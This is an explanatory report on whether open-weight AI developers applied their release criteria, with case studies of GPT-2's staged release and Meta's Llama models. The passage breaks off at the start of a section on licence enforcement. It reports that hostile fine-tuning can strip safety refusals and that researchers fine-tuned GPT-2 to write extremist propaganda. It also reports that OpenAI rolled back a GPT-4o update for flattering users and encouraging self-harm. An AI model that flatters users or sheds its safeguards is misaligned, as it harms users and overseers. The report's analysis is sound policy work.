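# Were published release criteria for open-weight AI models ever applied?

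## What release criteria are and how outsiders can test whether they were applied

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The policy report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes these parameters, or weights, as the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples of open-weight models. Most such models are not open source in the strict sense, because their developers don't release the training code and data. With open weights, people can run a model on private data, adapt it to a neglected language, or study its internal workings.

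Some developers that publish model weights also publish release criteria, which are conditions a model must meet before its weights are released. These criteria matter more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, which users access through an app or a programming interface while it runs on the developer's servers.

### Why developers cannot undo a release

A company that hosts a model keeps control of it after launch. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, the host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and switch the model off. The host loses all of these powers over downloaded copies. Other people can retrain a copy, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it for cheaper hardware and pass the result on, and the developer may never know.

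Deleting the original file helps only a little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, platforms such as Hugging Face can stop many casual users by taking a model down, but determined users can still find copies that others have stored or uploaded again. The developer of an open-weight model also can't make users install a corrected version, whereas a company that hosts a model can update it for everyone at once.

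*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

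A hosted service runs a model together with other software, typically classifiers that read each prompt and answer and block the harmful ones. These filters are not in the weights, so even if a developer publishes one with the model, a downloader can leave it off. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models, their tests and their limits, therefore warns businesses that they may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections of OpenAI's hosted products.

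A downloaded model still refuses harmful requests because safety training changes its weights, but hostile fine-tuning (further training aimed at misuse) can remove those refusals. Casper and colleagues estimate that even the best tamper-resistant training has withstood only several hundred steps of such fine-tuning when other teams attacked it. In its July 2026 statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines concludes that a developer cannot count refusals as a durable safeguard for open weights.

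Almost everything therefore depends on what the developer checks before uploading the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also argue that the capability limit should be lower for open weights, because a capability that is tolerable in a monitored service may not be tolerable in a file that anyone can alter.

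### Four kinds of criterion

A release criterion is a condition that a developer says must hold before it publishes a model's weights. Many appear in safety frameworks, the policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Others are in model cards, blog posts or licences. Release criteria come in four kinds, and the gpt-oss release contains an example of each.

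The least demanding kind of release criterion requires a developer to run a test. OpenAI holds that testing of open weights should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. A requirement to test does not by itself commit a developer to anything about the result.

A release criterion needs a threshold, meaning a result that rules out release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used the level it calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations, and AI self-improvement. Other thresholds are relative and concern marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what available models and tools already allow. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this kind of comparison for its Inkling models. A model that fails a relative threshold today can pass unchanged in six months if a competitor has released an equally capable model by then. The *International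 AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can together produce a large increase in total risk.

Other criteria are steps in a process, such as approval by a named body or staged release, in which access widens gradually. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the gpt-oss tests. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access through a programming interface, and released the weights last, after the safety evaluations were complete.

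Unlike the rest, licence conditions bind the user. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), for instance, applies to anyone who downloads the company's weights or uses a modified version of them. But Tse and colleagues point to evidence that use restrictions are often left out when people upload modified versions of a model.

Each kind of criterion leaves different evidence. A test produces results that the developer can publish, and a licence is public from the start. An internal approval may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

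### Five questions for an outsider

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures. Somebody who has only public documents can do a thinner version of this, by asking five things about each criterion and each release:

1. Did the developer publish the criterion before the release?
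2. Did the criterion apply to this model?
3. Is there dated evidence that the developer took the step?
4. Did the outcome change, through a delay, a withheld size or an altered model?
5. Could the result have been "no"?

The first test is whether a criterion was published before the release, because one written afterwards can always be made to fit. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers state which attackers they have in mind before testing, much as medical researchers file pre-analysis plans before a trial. The same reasoning applies to release criteria in general, but developers often publish them too late. Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* after it had released Inkling. Z.AI and Concordia AI published their joint framework after the release of GLM-5.3, which the framework cites as an example.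 Both documents may accurately describe what the companies did, but they could not have bound the companies at the time of release.

Many apparent breaches of release criteria are not breaches, because the criteria did not cover the model in question. In 2023 a group of AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the terms. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, with GPT-4 as one of the examples, so a company could have published the weights of a weaker model without this testing and still kept its promise. The September version instead set the threshold at the company's own most advanced model.

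A similar problem arises when a developer has written its threshold for hosted models, because the test may measure the model with its filters on. Such a test shows little about the downloadable version. The relevant test is an unguarded evaluation, which runs the model without those filters, as a downloader would.

A model card with test results is good evidence that a developer applied its release criteria, and a report by an outside tester is better. A statement that the company takes safety seriously is not good evidence. Even a detailed card is usually the developer's own account, but it lists tests that other people can repeat on the published weights, which gives the developer some reason to be accurate.

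A changed outcome is the most visible sign that a developer applied a criterion, but an unchanged outcome is only weak evidence that it did not. A developer that applies a threshold scrupulously will still release a model on the planned day if the model is nowhere near that threshold. The deciding question in such cases is whether the model could have failed, which requires a stated failing result and a test that is hard enough for some model to fail. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its post is a high-level framework and not a complete release standard, and promises stop conditions later. Even when a test is serious, passing it has a limited meaning. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

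### Three verdicts

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. Each verdict applies to one criterion and one release, not to the company as a whole.

A criterion counts as *shown applied* only if the developer published it in advance, it covered the model, and there is dated evidence that the developer took the step it called for. That step must also have either changed the outcome or been capable of producing a result that weighed against release.

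*Shown not applied* requires positive evidence of a lapse. For example, the developer admits that it skipped a step, publishes the weights before the date of a required test, or releases a model whose test results fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

The many remaining cases are classed as *cannot be told*, because a developer that published nothing may still have applied its criteria. Wang and colleagues scored companies on each part of the White House commitments, giving a one if public documents showed that the company had met it and a zero otherwise. A zero could therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing it. They acknowledge this and note that some firms have security reasons for not disclosing their work. Casper and colleagues give the same warning about their table of the safeguards that developers report, where "no mention" does not imply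 that the developer did nothing. Such scores are useful for measuring disclosure, but they do not prove a breach.

It is also a mistake to assume that a developer applied release criteria when it has published no evidence of doing so. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. Both companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders, the three write, "can only take their word for it".

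### Why an ordinary release proves little

Most releases happen roughly when people expect them, with no public sign that the decision was difficult. How much should this change anyone's view of whether the developer applies its criterion?

Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to judge whether release criteria were applied. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* uses the rule's odds form for case studies. The odds of a hypothesis after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is about equally likely either way has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds, as *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of the textbook *Integrated Inferences*, illustrates with medical tests.

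Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.50 that a developer applies its criterion. The numbers that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

| What the public sees | Probability if applied | Probability if not applied | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Delay with a published test | 0.15 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.83 |
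| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.71 |

If an observer starts with even odds that a developer applies its criteria, a release on schedule changes the probability to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 0.46, so the observer has learned almost nothing. A delay with a published test raises it to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.03), or about 0.83, only because such delays are rare among developers that do not apply their criteria.

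Each ordinary release lowers the observer's belief slightly. Five in a row would take it from 0.50 to about 0.30, and about nine would cancel one documented delay. But this assumes that each release is independent evidence, which it often isn't. If all five models were small and far below any threshold, even the strictest developer would have released them on time. The two probabilities in the first row are then nearly equal, and the belief should barely change.

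The method's main weakness is the choice of numbers. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives an invented example in which a researcher has twelve observations about the collapse of a democracy, nine of which favour one explanation. With the strengths this researcher assigns, the evidence favours that explanation by 156,250 to 1. A colleague who agrees about the direction of every observation, but thinks each one weaker, gets about 15 to 1. The table above is no more robust. With different numbers, though, an on-time release would still be weak evidence and a documented delay would still be stronger, so long as developers without a working criterion rarely produce documented delays.

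### Silent refusals and convenient delays

Even a careful reading of the release record can mislead, because a developer that tests a model, dislikes the result and shelves it need not tell anyone. If one company trains ten models and quietly drops three because they fail its criterion, while another has no criterion and releases all seven models it trains, both will have seven releases and no visible refusals. Outsiders who count releases can't tell which company applied a criterion.

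Knowing that an unreleased model exists does not show whether release criteria were applied to it. Google described its Flamingo model publicly but gave users no access to it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as an example of a fully closed system. A developer might keep a model closed because it failed a safety test, because it was expensive to support, or because rivals would have learned from it. Without a stated reason and some evidence for it, an unpublished model or model size belongs under "cannot be told".

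The second problem is that delays have many causes. A model may be late because it scores badly against a competitor, because the company is short of computing power, or because lawyers are still arguing over the licence. The developer looks better if it cites "more safety testing", which may also be partly true. This raises the table's probability of seeing a delay with a published test from a developer that does not apply its criterion. If that figure is 0.10 instead of 0.03, belief that the developer applies its criterion rises only to 0.60 after the delay.

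Competition makes it somewhat less likely that a company would delay a release for long just for show. Zhang notes that commercial and geopolitical pressure discourages any single developer from holding back, so a long delay can put a company at a disadvantage. A company's willingness to accept that disadvantage is evidence that it had some reason for the delay, but not that the reason was safety. To tell whether it was, an outsider needs to know which tests the developer ran during the delay, what the results were, and whether the weights it published differ from the ones it had planned to publish.

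## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release with published reasons

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It was weak by present standards, staying coherent for about a page and sometimes making errors such as describing fires burning under water. But when OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over almost nine months and gave reasons at each step, so outsiders can follow the decision in unusual detail.

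### The timetable

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a small model while the large one stayed private |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar system |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Useful applications had appeared and OpenAI had found no malicious ones |
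| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | The full model was only slightly more convincing, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

In its early posts, OpenAI gave the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. These figures refer to the same models but use an older count. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) is the source for the date of the last release.

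The staged release was less planned than its timetable suggests. OpenAI's February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), does not mention stages. OpenAI released the small model, withheld the large one along with the dataset and training code, called the decision an experiment, and promised to discuss its strategy publicly in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in an update that May, which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

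### What OpenAI said it would watch

In February OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications of such systems.

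The May update was more specific. OpenAI said the purpose of the stages was to let people assess each model, discuss its implications and evaluate the effects of one release before the next. It also named factors that it had weighed in releasing the 355-million-parameter model:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size
- how much human work the process still needed
- how soon others were likely to replicate and publish the model
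- evidence of actual use, with expert guesses about use that nobody could observe
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as a generator of product reviews
- demand for beneficial uses
- advice from experts and other interested parties

The list is reasonable, but OpenAI attached no number to any item and did not say how it would weigh one against another. For example, the same model could have both high demand for good uses and a high risk of bad ones.

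In August OpenAI came closer to setting a condition for release. It said it planned to release the full model "in a few months", but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could plausibly change the plan. It also published a technical report on what it had learned so far.

### What the partners found

Four outside organisations studied both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. Cornell University tested how readily people believed generated text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism looked at how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether generated text could still be detected after the model was fine-tuned.

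Two Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, showed people articles produced with GPT-2 and articles from the *New York Times*. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the *Times* articles. A person had generated the samples and periodically selected some to show, to imitate a disinformation team, so the 72% reflects the combined work of a person and the model. In August, OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

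By November, researchers at Cornell had asked readers to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model, and 6.91 for the full model. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

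This is an early marginal-risk argument, and it shows how small increases can add up. OpenAI used a model it had released eleven weeks earlier as the baseline. Compared with the May model, the full version gained 0.84 points, which OpenAI called significant. The score also leaves out much of what OpenAI had feared in February, which was deceptive text *at scale*. It measures how far readers believe one finished article, which is a poor guide to how cheaply someone could produce ten thousand.

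The Middlebury researchers tested misuse more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, as a hostile downloader might, and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI published this result when it released the full model.

OpenAI had picked its own partners, which limited their independence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release, partly because auditors may seem at risk of losing that access if they share unflattering results. The Middlebury finding became public even though it was unflattering.

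### The detector and the search for misuse

Releasing GPT-2 would be less risky if software could reliably detect its text. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for real use. It put the accuracy of existing machine-learning methods in the low to mid 90s, and lower if the model generating the text had been fine-tuned.

For the November release, OpenAI built its own detector by training two sizes of RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector caught about 95% of the generated text. OpenAI judged this too low to rely on the detector alone and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as information about the account that posted a text.

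An accuracy of 95% falls far short when machine-written posts are rare. If 100 posts out of 10,000 are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the figure would be about 91%.

So the detector missed the only demanding numerical standard that OpenAI had published before the last release. OpenAI had offered the figure as an estimate of what a useful detector would need, not as a condition for release, so missing it was not a breach. It argued that the detection problem was a reason to release the model, because researchers with the full weights could build better detectors. Its own tests gave this argument some support, because detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate and robust.

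OpenAI also reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. However, it could not monitor downloaded copies and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, so it might well have reported the same even if some misuse was happening.

### Independent copies

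Other people were rebuilding the model that OpenAI was holding back. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained his own version. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, with free computing power from a Google research programme. He intended to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

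OpenAI wrote on 20 August that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, although more than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2. By the end of that month, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had publicly released the weights of their full-size replication. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that a strategy of delay relies on a model being hard to copy, and that two students with no experience of language modelling had just copied this one.

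For about the last ten weeks of the delay, then, OpenAI was withholding something that a determined person could get elsewhere. The delay had more effect between February and August, when anyone who wanted the full model had to train it themselves or know someone who had.

### Could anything have stopped the last release?

OpenAI had no release criterion in place when it made the February decision. It cited its Charter, published the year before, which predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future but set no test that a model could pass or fail.

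The later releases are easier to judge. From May onwards, OpenAI had a published process of releasing larger sizes gradually and having partners study the biggest ones first. The process named the two remaining models, dated posts document the steps, and the public got both models later than it otherwise would have. The staged process therefore counts as shown to have been applied to those two releases.

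OpenAI never said what credibility score, detection rate or amount of misuse would keep the full model private, and it decided what the results meant after seeing them. The Middlebury team's propaganda models were arguably the kind of partner finding that OpenAI had said could change its plan, but OpenAI had not committed to changing the plan in response. It is therefore unclear whether a worse result would have stopped the release.

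There is some reason to doubt it. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a test case of a full staged release. That plan dated only from May. A full staged release has to end with the full model, so wanting to complete the test case was itself a reason to publish.

### The critics and OpenAI's replies

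In February, many researchers thought OpenAI was withholding the large model as a publicity stunt. The Next Web reported complaints that OpenAI had given journalists early access under embargo while researchers had not seen the model. If the researchers were right, the delay is weaker evidence of caution, because it brought OpenAI attention without requiring it to give up much. But publicity doesn't explain the following months well, because a company that wanted only headlines had no need to arrange outside studies and then publish awkward results.

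Others objected that withholding the model harmed research. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the decision slowed researchers down "without actually having a real long-term safety impact". Cohen told MIT Technology Review that large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output, so withholding them hindered detection more than it hindered copying the models. OpenAI had partly met this objection in May by publishing about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, including the sizes it was withholding. But samples are a poor substitute for a model that researchers can retrain and test.

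OpenAI's replies were mostly about uncertainty and precedent. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. Their colleague Dario Amodei said the designers of social networks had not considered what their products might do to democracy. In August, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staging had achieved little because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent.

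OpenAI later sounded more like its critics. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", from a time when the company expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap and was practising for that moment. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, called this a rewriting of history, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that no part of the decision was based on expecting a sudden leap and that OpenAI had shared lessons at every step. The 2019 posts mostly support him, since they are about spam, impersonation and fake news. Clark's remark about building up examples sounds a little like practice, but he did not mention a leap.

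### How later staged releases differ

A few other developers copied the method in 2019. Hugging Face adopted a similar staged release, as did the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator that matched the size of models already public.

Later developers have more often staged access to a model than released it in successively larger sizes. OpenAI offered its next models, starting with GPT-3, through an API from June 2020, and did not release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them after 12 days. Z.AI also hosted GLM-5.3 before it released the weights in 2026.

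Staging access lets a developer host a model and watch how people use it before deciding whether to publish its weights. With GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI had to guess how people would use the full model from scattered signs of how they were using smaller ones. The use a developer observes may differ from what it expected. After two years of running a hosted service, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

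## Meta's Llama models, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI controlled the release of GPT-2 by holding back the larger sizes. When Meta began its Llama series in 2023, it instead restricted who could download the weights, but it soon gave up most of that control. Its remaining conditions were in licences, in the papers and model cards published with each release and, from February 2025, in a safety framework.

### The first LLaMA: access by application

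Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to the accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size. Meta intended the release for researchers, who it hoped would make such models more robust and less toxic. They had to apply for the weights, and the licence was non-commercial, as *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes.

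About a week later somebody leaked the weights, and anyone could download them without applying. In response, a company acting for Meta sent a copyright request on 20 March asking the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a repository for downloading LLaMA. GitHub (2023) applied the request to the repository and all its copies, 403 in total.

Meta screened the people who applied for LLaMA but set no condition that the model itself had to meet, so no test result would have kept the weights private. Outsiders can't tell how strictly Meta screened applicants without a count of those it refused. The screening hardly mattered after the weights leaked, because people could then get them without applying.

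### Llama 2 and the missing 34-billion-parameter model

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, reported training four sizes, but Meta published only three:

| Parameters | Training time (GPU hours) | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 184,320 | 45.3 | Yes |
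| 13 billion | 368,640 | 54.8 | Yes |
| 34 billion | 1,038,336 | 62.6 | No |
| 70 billion | 1,720,320 | 68.9 | Yes |

Meta withheld both 34-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the base model and the one tuned for conversation, Llama 2-Chat. It explained in a footnote that it was delaying the release because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red teaming means having people attack a model to find harmful behaviour.

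Meta's stated reason for withholding the 34-billion-parameter model makes most sense as a rule of procedure, that each size needs enough red teaming of its own before release. The model does not look like a failed experiment, since it used 31% of the family's training time and scored between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models on seven of eight groups of benchmarks. The exception was mathematics, where it scored 24.2 against 28.7 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Nor was it capable enough to be uniquely dangerous, because Meta published the 70-billion-parameter model, which beat it on all eight.

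Meta apparently trained the 34-billion-parameter model on different machines from the other sizes, which may explain why time ran short for it. Touvron and colleagues list chip power of 350 watts for that model, which matches Meta's production cluster, and 400 watts for the rest, which matches its research cluster. The 34-billion-parameter model may have finished training later, though the paper gives no completion dates.

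Meta never released the model, although the word "delaying" had implied that it would. In December 2024, *Exploring the Potential of Llama Models in Automated Code Refinement* (2024) still listed only the other three sizes as available online. Meta may have completed the red teaming and disliked the results, or it may never have resumed the work.

Code Llama's release makes the footnote harder to interpret. In August 2023, a month after Llama 2, Meta published this family of programming models, including one with 34 billion parameters. According to *Code Llama* (2023), Meta based the family on Llama 2 and licensed it for research and commercial use. The 34-billion-parameter version therefore almost certainly began as the Llama 2 base model that Meta was withholding.

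The footnote may still have been true. Code Llama had further training and a narrower purpose, and a general chatbot needs red teaming on many subjects that seldom come up with a programming assistant. But the Code Llama family also included versions tuned to follow instructions, and anyone could fine-tune the 34-billion-parameter weights for general conversation without any red teaming. Withholding the chat model after August therefore protected the public very little. Lack of time also became a weaker explanation with every month. The most likely explanation is that Meta already had a better model and saw little point in finishing this one.

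The 34-billion-parameter model is still the best evidence in the Llama series that a testing requirement changed a release. Meta named the missing test at the time and did not release the weights. However, it published the condition and the decision in the same footnote, and it never defined "sufficiently". Because the condition did not precede the decision, the case falls under "cannot be told".

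### Llama 3 and the Frontier AI Framework

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters, that July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes both. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to set risk thresholds, but Meta did not publish any until February 2025. When it released Llama 3 and 3.1, it had not yet told the public which test results would rule out a release.

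The Frontier AI Framework filled this gap on 3 February 2025. In it, Meta (2025) listed catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons. One example is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Another is small groups with little skill gaining the ability to make known biological or chemical weapons. For each outcome Meta wrote "threat scenarios" describing an essential part of how someone might bring it about, and it sorted models by how much they would help:

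| Risk level | Meaning | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help towards a threat scenario | Release the model |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Keep it inside a core research team and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The scenario could happen only with this model, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |

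Under the Framework, Meta first compares a planned model with similar existing ones, then assesses the risks, tests the model and adds safeguards. Reviewers consider the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or demands further safeguards.

This is a real release criterion, because a "high" rating rules out publication, but it is loosely defined. Meta said it had no fixed set of tests for every model and that the science was too immature for numerical limits, so senior staff decide what counts as significant help. Meta could also revise its threat scenarios after a worrying result. If a model enabled one scenario but other barriers still prevented catastrophe, Meta could add those barriers to the Framework as new scenarios and move the model from critical to high. Meta would still have to lower the risk further before releasing the model.

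The Framework tests for marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available. It counts an outcome only if nobody could achieve it, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools.

*Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, from the Center for AI Policy, welcomes the admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but objects that Meta considered only deliberate misuse and not what AI agents might do by themselves. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* describes the commitment as very high-level, the cyber threshold as very high and the planned safeguards as unpromising. The complaint about safeguards matters most for open weights, because Meta's examples include misuse filters and blocking by location, which work on a hosted service but not on a downloaded copy.

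Compared with its peers' policies, though, Meta's was fairly complete. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements, such as conditions for halting a release. Meta's was one of six that had all nine. The comparison did not cover whether companies followed their policies.

### Did Meta apply the Framework to Llama 4?

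Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, two months after publishing the Framework, so this time the criterion clearly came before the release.

It is less clear whether the Framework covered these models. Its opening section applies it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while its glossary defines frontier AI as models that exceed them. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a launch report in the newsletter The Batch, recorded Meta's claim that Llama 4 beat closed rivals in three size classes. Having made that claim, Meta couldn't easily argue that its models fell below the frontier, though it could try under the glossary's narrower definition.

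The model card contains signs of the process. In the copy on NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025) page, Meta describes expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks. For cybersecurity, Meta says it identified the abilities an attacker would need and built challenges to test for them. The card also uses the Framework's vocabulary when it refers to "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes", but it does not mention the Framework or give the models a risk level.

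Meta also reported almost no results. The *Meta Transparency Report*, in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scored Llama 4, quotes Meta's claim in its own version of the card that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". The card has no matching conclusion for chemical and biological weapons. CRFM gave Meta credit for publishing thresholds but none for publishing risk results, naming outside testers or describing the stages of release. As with the White House scores, a zero here shows only that Meta did not disclose the information.

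It is also unclear how far the tests reflect what someone who downloads the model could do. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Llama together with Llama Guard 3, a separate filter for prompts and answers. Meta doesn't specify whether the weapons and cyber tests used the filter, or whether it fine-tuned the models towards misuse first. Such details matter because a result is useful to outsiders only if they know which model produced it. In a case involving a popularity ranking rather than a safety test, The Decoder reported that Meta had entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on a popular chatbot leaderboard, not the version it released.

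The public record does not show whether Meta applied the Framework to Llama 4. Meta tested for the right kinds of danger, and both Llama 4 models may have been far below the "high" risk level. But no public document assigns Llama 4 a risk level, gives the evidence for it and records who approved the release.

### Behemoth: announced but never released

Meta announced a third, much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, alongside Scout and Maverick. Behemoth was still training at the time, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of the public record. Meta has not released its weights.

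Meta delayed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Nusca (2025) in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. None of the reported reasons concerned safety. Meta had never publicly committed to a launch date, but it had reportedly moved the launch from April to June and then to the autumn or later. A spokesperson declined to comment to the *Journal*.

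The research firm SemiAnalysis later offered a technical explanation, which Analytics India Magazine reported. To save memory, Meta had split long texts into fixed blocks, and when processing each part of a text, the model could use only earlier material from the same block. It therefore had trouble following arguments that crossed from one block into the next. This would have made Behemoth worse at long chains of reasoning, and so a disappointing flagship.

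Meta gave a safety-related reason for holding back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It gave none for Behemoth, which also went unreleased and which journalists reported was performing poorly. Behemoth is therefore not evidence that Meta applied its Framework. It is also not evidence that Meta failed to apply it, because Meta never published the weights and so never reached the point at which the Framework required a decision.

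### What the licences required

From Llama 2 onwards, Meta let most businesses use its models. The best-known exception, as worded in the Llama 4 licence, is that a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse at its "sole discretion". A company that reaches 700 million users after the release is not affected. The exception protects Meta from its biggest competitors and has little to do with safety.

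The acceptable-use policy comes closer to a safety condition. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3, for example, forbids generating fake reviews, passing off the model's output as human, and hiding a system's known dangers from its users. It also gives an email address for reporting violations.

Meta later added regional limits. Its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 withheld rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the European Union and companies based there. They could still use other companies' products built on those models. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4, where it covered every model the company released, because Scout and Maverick are both multimodal.

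In November 2024, Meta announced that US agencies working on defence and national security, and their contractors, could use Llama, although Meta's use policy prohibited military applications. Since Meta can waive a prohibition for users it chooses, the policy is a weaker guarantee to the public than its wording suggests.

### Has Meta enforced them?

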